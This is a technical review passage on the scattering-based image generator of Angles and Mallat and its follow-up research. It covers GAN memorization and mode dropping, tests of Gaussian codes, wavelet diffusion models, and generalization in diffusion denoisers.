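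New images are also blurry for a reason that more memory would not fix. Faces that differ only in the placement of individual hairs can have nearly the same code. The expected absolute error is lowest when the network gives each pixel its median brightness over all the faces that fit the code. If the hairs could lie anywhere, this median hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so the hair comes out smooth. A discriminator can classify smooth hair as fake, so training pushes a GAN's generator to produce individual hairs, even though they match no particular photograph. Some of the difference in sharpness between the two methods may therefore come from their loss functions rather than from how they use memory.

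Angles and Mallat also found that about 70% of the generator's activations are zero, on average across the images, and they suggest that this sparsity is essential to how the network regularizes the inversion. They relate the differences in accuracy to the sparsity of the images' wavelet coefficients. Polygons have few large coefficients, faces have more, and bedrooms more still, so bedrooms take up more memory. The 70% figure is weak evidence on its own, because a rectifier whose inputs are spread evenly around zero already outputs zero half the time. Angles and Mallat did not vary the sparsity to see whether accuracy changed, and they say that the link between sparsity and memory capacity is not yet fully understood.

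### Blurring images or forgetting them

According to Angles and Mallat, when memory is limited, their method keeps every training image but blurs it, whereas a GAN produces sharp images but seems to "forget" some of the training images. They credit this finding to Bojanowski and colleagues, who had suggested that mode dropping might be "more a feature than a bug", because a small generator that leaves out part of the data can generate the rest well.

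Bojanowski and colleagues were more cautious than the citation suggests. Their DCGAN could reproduce its own images almost perfectly, at over 50 decibels, but it reproduced real bedrooms less accurately than GLO did and reproduced faces seen from the side poorly. They took this as evidence that GANs concentrate on a subset of the data. But the DCGAN's errors were spread much like those of the other models, and they could not identify the subset.

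A GAN that had memorized some of its training photographs and forgotten the others should reproduce the memorized ones better than it reproduces new photographs. Webster and colleagues looked for this difference in three GANs trained on 26,000 faces, including a DCGAN and the network of Karras and colleagues. For each training face and each held-out face, they searched for the noise vector whose generated image was closest. The median errors on the two groups differed by at most slightly more than 2%, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of errors. Their variant of GLO clearly overfitted when trained on 8,192 faces, but not detectably when trained on 26,000. The test could miss a handful of memorized faces, but the result gives no sign that these GANs had memorized part of the training set and forgotten the rest.

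Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, looked for outright copies in samples from small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs of animals and vehicles. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most a quarter of the usual distance between neighbouring real images. They found no copies from thirteen VAEs and GANs trained on 50 to 50,000 images. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, did copy when trained on few images. Training on 200 images produced 401 copies in 500 samples, while the same amount of training on 1,000 images produced at most six.

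But GANs can store their training images under special conditions. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) removed most of the randomness from training. They gave a DCGAN-like generator 12,800 fixed noise vectors for 12,800 small images and updated it on batches of 3,200 images. The generator then reproduced nearly the whole training set. On faces, the average pixel difference between a training image and the nearest generated one was 6.6 out of 255, compared with 32.6 with batches of 50. The generator and the objective were the same both times, so limited capacity cannot have forced the GAN trained on smaller batches to drop images. Limited capacity might still force a GAN to drop images from a larger set, and Angles and Mallat's training set contains about eighty times as many pixel values.

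*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) further supports the idea that GANs leave out kinds of content. It compares photographs of churches with the output of a GAN trained on them. People, cars and fences take up less of the generated images than of the real ones. The GAN tends to omit these objects rather than draw them badly, which keeps the average quality of its images high.

How much a GAN omits depends heavily on its design. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 possible combinations of three handwritten digits. The DCGAN produced 99 of them, the later StyleGAN2 produced 940, and the paper's own GAN produced all 1,000. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists models' recall on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs. Recall is roughly the share of real images that fall within the range of what a model generates.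 It is 0.28 for BigGAN-deep and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, both GANs, and 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. So the choice between blurring and forgetting applies more to the DCGAN than to GANs in general.

A GAN that produces every kind of image can still lack variety within each kind. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) demonstrates this with several clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary GAN missed some of the clusters. Adding a penalty on the discriminator's gradient recovered the missing clusters, but the generated points remained bunched together within each cluster.

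## Tests, extensions and later theory, 2018 to 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper as a poster in 2018. Angles and Mallat put their code online, and groups in Nanjing and Southampton later rebuilt the face generator. The training procedure compares reconstructions with their originals but does not include any test of what the generator produces from noise, and much of the follow-up work dealt with this gap.

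### Music, and a check on the samples

In *Music Generation and Transformation with Moment Matching-Scattering Inverse Networks*, Andreux and Mallat (2018) applied the method to single notes from keyboards and flutes, and to eight-second extracts from Beethoven's piano sonatas. Their scattering transform averages over a quarter of a second. For whitening, a linear filter predicts each vector of scattering coefficients from the previous four, and the prediction errors serve as the code. To make new music, the program replaces these errors with noise, runs the filter in reverse and passes the result to a convolutional network.

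They also added a term to the loss that concerns samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MM} = \left\| \overline{S_K x_i} - \overline{S_K G(z_i)} \right\|^2 .$$

Here $S_K$ is a scattering transform with a much shorter window, $x_i$ is a training recording and $z_i$ is fresh noise. The bars stand for averages over time and examples. The term is small when generated music has, on average, the same energy in each frequency band as real music.

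The distance between samples and training music was 38.7 without this term and 0.176 with it. Held-out recordings had a distance of 0.334, so a generator trained by inversion alone produced samples more than a hundred times as far from the training music as other real recordings were. The likely cause is that the codes of real music differ from Gaussian white noise. If they had the same distribution, reconstructions would have been just as far off on average, but Andreux and Mallat found that reconstructions of test music sounded similar to the originals, up to minor artifacts. The reversed filter may have added to the error, because the convolutional network received real scattering vectors in the inversion part of training, rather than vectors built up from noise.

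The samples' score of 0.176 is a distance to the training set that training minimized, so it does not make them more typical of Beethoven than the held-out recordings. This distance also compares only averages, so it can't ensure variety. Andreux and Mallat measured how far individual pieces typically lie from the average, and got 6.69 for the training music and 3.51 for the samples. Arora and colleagues found a similar weakness in discriminators of limited size.

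The added term also improved reconstruction of test music, lowering the error from 0.37 to 0.31, though the error on training music rose from 0.16 to 0.23.

Interpolation also worked on sound. Given a code halfway between those of two notes five semitones apart, the generator produced a single note of intermediate pitch, whereas averaging the waveforms would have sounded both notes at once. Some high overtones were garbled, and Andreux and Mallat expect this interpolation to work only over a limited range of pitch, set by a filter one octave wide. They concede that their music is not as good as that of the best audio generators of the time.

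### Learning which codes are realistic

Another remedy is to learn the distribution of the codes instead of assuming it is Gaussian. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues did this in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), where they describe Angles and Mallat's paper as concurrent work. They trained a GAN on 32×32 ImageNet photographs to produce scattering coefficients instead of pixels. To turn the coefficients into a picture, they start from faint noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the picture's coefficients match the GAN's. They judged the results similar to those of other methods but gave no score.

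With $J = 2$, each of these images has 3,072 pixel values and 15,552 scattering coefficients, so most sets of coefficients do not correspond to any image. Oyallon and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They did not build the constraints that coefficients must meet to come from an image into their networks, so the GAN had to learn them from examples.

Their reconstructions also bear on Angles and Mallat's choice of scale $J$. They recovered a 256×256 image well for $J$ up to 4. At $J = 5$ and 6, gradient descent found images with almost the same coefficients as the original but with several wrong corners and borders. The ratio of coefficients to pixel values, which doesn't depend on image size, falls below one between $J = 4$ and $J = 5$, so the simple count that Angles and Mallat relied on correctly indicated where recovery would get worse in this case.

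Ziomek and Farrahi tested the Gaussian assumption by repeating the 2018 set-up for faces and running two standard normality tests on each of the 512 coordinates. At the 5% level, one test rejected normality for 46 coordinates and the other for 51, where chance alone would give about 26. At the 1% level, the tests rejected it for 19 and 24, against about five by chance. Some coordinates are therefore not Gaussian, though about nine in ten passed at the 5% level. Ziomek and Farrahi do not state how many images they used in each test, and how much a pass means depends on that number.

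They then write, incorrectly, that perfectly Gaussian coordinates would be independent because whitening has removed the correlations. This is true only if the coordinates are *jointly* Gaussian. For example, if $X$ is a zero-mean Gaussian variable and a coin toss decides whether $Y$ equals $X$ or $-X$, then both are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, but $X$ determines $Y$ up to its sign. Tests of single coordinates can therefore show that the codes are not Gaussian white noise, but cannot confirm that they are. The mistake makes the case against Angles and Mallat look weaker than it is, since even the coordinates that passed the tests may depend on each other.

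Ziomek and Farrahi also varied the two leading coordinates while holding the other 510 at zero. A given value of one coordinate produced a realistic image only with certain values of the other, which they take as a sign of dependence. But the values they used were $\pm 5$ and $\pm 10$. If these are in whitened units, even $\pm 5$ is five standard deviations from the mean, where a generator would have had almost no training examples however the codes were distributed.

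Ziomek and Farrahi's best evidence comes from replacing the noise with codes drawn from a small VAE, which they fitted to the 512-number codes of the training faces. The generator, which inverts the embedding, turned these new codes into much better faces, some of which they call arguably indistinguishable from real people. A small GAN fitted to the codes helped less and produced faces that were very similar to one another. Since only the source of the codes changed, the generator's limited capacity cannot be the only cause of the poor samples of 2018.

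Ziomek and Farrahi also relied on visual evidence and reported no quality score. They did not check whether the improved faces were close copies of training faces. The generator reproduces training images more accurately than new ones, so if the VAE returned codes close to those of training images, the samples would look better without being new.

The fix gives up part of the original aim because it requires training an encoder or a discriminator. But these networks are small. The VAE took 17 minutes to train and the GAN 10, compared with almost 28 hours for the network that turns codes into images. Ziomek and Farrahi think the main practical advantage is that the unstable part of training is quick to repeat, while the slow part is ordinary regression.

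### Blaming the linear step for overfitting

The generator's errors on new images are a separate problem from its errors on noise. In *Fractional Wavelet-Based Generative Scattering Networks*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2021) ran Angles's software and attributed the overfitting to principal component analysis (PCA), the linear step that shortens the image code. They argued that flattening the scattering coefficients into one long list loses the relations between positions and channels. Their replacement keeps the spatial grid and shortens the code by averaging groups of second-layer channels. They compared the two methods on greyscale images, using codes of equal length.

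| Images | Method | Training PSNR | Test PSNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PCA | 23.08 | 17.92 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Averaged channels | 20.15 | 18.10 | 2.05 |
| CelebA | PCA | 23.81 | 20.53 | 3.28 |
| CelebA | Averaged channels | 22.75 | 19.77 | 2.98 |

The gap closed on CIFAR-10 mostly because the network fitted its training images worse. The new method did worse on both training and test images of CelebA faces. The two versions also used somewhat different generators, so even the small gain on CIFAR-10 may not come from how the code was shortened.

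The face codes in this comparison had 4,160 numbers, about eight times as many as in 2018, but test accuracy with PCA was close to the original 21.17 decibels. Angles and Mallat used colour images, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a longer code alone does not help the network reconstruct new faces.

Wu and colleagues also tried fractional wavelets, which have an adjustable parameter that ordinary wavelets lack. The best setting raised test PSNR on faces from 21.17 to 21.51. But the paper also reports 20.53 for ordinary wavelets with PCA on the same dataset, and the 0.64 gap between the two baseline figures is larger than the 0.34 gain. Averaging the images from two differently tuned networks raised the score to about 22.3.

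All these scores compare a reconstruction with its original, so they don't directly measure the quality of images generated from noise. Wu and colleagues make the same point about GANs, since PSNR requires a real image to compare with each sample. They also noticed that when their network reconstructed images it had not been trained on, the results resembled training images, sometimes unrealistically, as one would expect of a generator that works partly as a memory.

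### Reaching Gaussian noise by adding noise

ML Anthology's *Mallat, Stephane*, a list of his publications, has two more papers with Angles, both from 2020, on image classification and on software for scattering transforms. By 2022 Mallat was working on diffusion models. These turn images into noise gradually and learn to reverse the process. Guth, De Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling*, a paper that Mallat co-wrote, describe the first half by

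$$x_t = e^{-t} x_0 + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2t}}\, z,$$

where $x_0$ is the image, $z$ is Gaussian white noise and $t$ is time. At $t = 5$, the image is down to less than 1% of its original strength and the rest is noise.

In the 2018 method, averaging was meant to make the codes Gaussian. A diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to the images until the result is as close to Gaussian white noise as desired, whatever the images are. The result retains almost nothing of the original image, so training a single network to invert it by regression, as in 2018, would not work. The model instead reverses the process in many small steps, each guided by a network trained to remove noise.

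Guth and colleagues used wavelets to reduce the number of steps. For Gaussian data, they proved an upper bound on the number of steps that grows like $\kappa^3$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the data over all directions. Photographs have far more energy in coarse variations than in fine ones. Under the spectrum that Guth and colleagues assume for photographs, $\kappa$ grows in proportion to the image's width, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by eight.

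Their model therefore generates a very small image first and then adds detail one scale at a time. At each scale, a diffusion model produces the wavelet coefficients, rescaled to have nearly equal variances, given the coarser image. The number of steps per scale then does not have to grow with image size. They proved this for Gaussian distributions and confirmed the speed-up numerically on a model from statistical physics and on images of faces.

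This design keeps two ideas from 2018, scale separation and whitening, but drops the claim that wavelet features of an image are Gaussian by themselves. Wavelet coefficients of photographs are mostly near zero with a few large values, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. Guth and colleagues rely on an older observation that the coefficients are much closer to Gaussian once the coarser image is known, because the large values tend to occur where the coarser image also has large variations.

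### An answer to the question about generalization

Angles and Mallat had asked why generators seem to generalize despite the curse of dimensionality. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, including Mallat, gave an answer for diffusion models in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained denoising networks on between one and 100,000 faces from CelebA, reduced to 80×80 pixels. Networks trained on few faces memorized them, but with 100,000 faces the errors on training and test images were essentially the same at every noise level. The 2018 scattering generator, trained on 65,536 larger images of faces, had about three times as much squared error on new faces as on its training faces. Its task was harder, though, because a denoiser starts from a noisy version of the image it has to produce.

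They then ran a test of generalization that the 2018 paper did not. They split the faces into two sets with no images in common, trained a network on each, and generated faces with both from the same starting noise. When the sets were small, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. When each set had 100,000 faces, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the images in either set. These faces therefore depend on what the two sets have in common rather than on particular photographs.

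The training objective also has a direct connection to the quality of samples. If $f$ is the trained denoiser and $f^\star$ the best possible one, Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_f) \le \int_0^\infty \left( \mathrm{MSE}(f,\sigma^2) - \mathrm{MSE}(f^\star,\sigma^2) \right) \sigma^{-3}\, d\sigma ,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real images, $p_f$ is the one that the model generates from, MSE is the mean squared error and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ on the left is zero only if the two distributions agree. In 2018, low reconstruction error guaranteed good samples only if the codes were Gaussian. This bound needs no such assumption. However, nobody knows the error of the best possible denoiser for photographs, so the bound can't certify a particular model. Two networks could also agree with each other and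 share the same mistake.

No method could learn an arbitrary distribution over images from 100,000 examples, so something must restrict what these networks learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the restriction in how the denoiser treats a noisy image $y$. For the networks they studied,

$$f(y) = \lambda_1 c_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 c_2 e_2 + \cdots$$

The denoiser in effect writes the noisy image as a sum of patterns $e_k$ with strengths $c_k$, then multiplies each strength by a factor $\lambda_k$ to keep the patterns that carry the image and suppress those that are mostly noise. A wavelet denoiser does the same with patterns fixed in advance, but here the patterns depend on the image. They are ripples that run along its contours and across its smooth regions, and the paper calls them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

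The researchers then changed the data to test whether the networks are biased toward such patterns or only learn them from faces. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, for which such patterns are known to be close to ideal, the networks performed almost as well as possible. Pictures of a single disk, varying only in position, size and two brightness levels, need just five patterns when the noise is weak. The networks used these five but also kept unnecessary ripples, which let some noise through. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroys contours but no information, the networks did much worse. These results suggest that the bias comes from the network and happens to suit photographs.

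In 2018, Angles and Mallat supplied prior knowledge about images by hand, using wavelets and stability to warping. The newer account is that a convolutional network already has suitable prior knowledge built in. Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not mathematically define the class of patterns these networks favour or derive it from the architecture. The account may also be too narrow, since transformers generate good images too. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence that convolutional diffusion models favour harmonic patterns, but finds that transformers do not appear to. None of this work explains why GANs generalize.

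In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) took a network trained only to remove noise from 64×64 photographs and averaged each of the 512 channels in its middle block over the whole image, giving 512 numbers that act as a code. Most images activate only some of the channels. Certain channels respond to almost everything, and others only to particular content such as dog faces or regular lattices.

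Recovering an image from this code is again an inverse problem. They ran the diffusion model from noise and adjusted the image at each step until its code matched the target, rather than training a network to return one answer. Different starting noise produced different images with similar layout and texture. Because sampling picks one of the images that fit the code, it avoids the 2018 generator's blurry compromise between them.

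### Generators with a frozen encoder

Several recent generators have the same three parts as Ziomek and Farrahi's: a fixed map from images to codes, a trained inverse, and a learned distribution of codes. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the first two parts to replace the VAE in latent diffusion models, which run the diffusion process on codes instead of pixels. The encoder is an existing vision network, usually DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen while a decoder learns to turn its codes back into images. Unlike a scattering transform, this encoder has already been trained on images.

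The codes are also much larger than those of 2018. For a 256×256 colour image, DINOv2 gives 256 vectors of 768 numbers, which is as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Angles and Mallat kept one number for every 96 pixel values.

Zheng and colleagues at first failed to learn the distribution of these codes. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better images. A large standard diffusion transformer scored 23.08 on the new codes, compared with 7.13 on a VAE's codes. They traced part of the problem to the network's width, which must be at least as large as the length of each code vector. After they widened the network, adjusted the noise levels and trained for longer, the FID on ImageNet was 1.51.

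They also added noise to the codes while training the decoder. Without this noise, the decoder would be trained only on the codes of real images, then used on generated codes that match none of them exactly. The problem was worse for the 2018 generator, because its inputs at generation were pure noise.

Of the three encoders compared, MAE gave the best reconstructions but DINOv2 gave the best generated images, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee good samples here either.

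The decoder's loss combines the $L^1$ term that Angles and Mallat used with a perceptual similarity term and a discriminator term. *RAE-AR* (2026) trains its decoder the same way but replaces the diffusion model with an autoregressive one, which generates the code in sequence.
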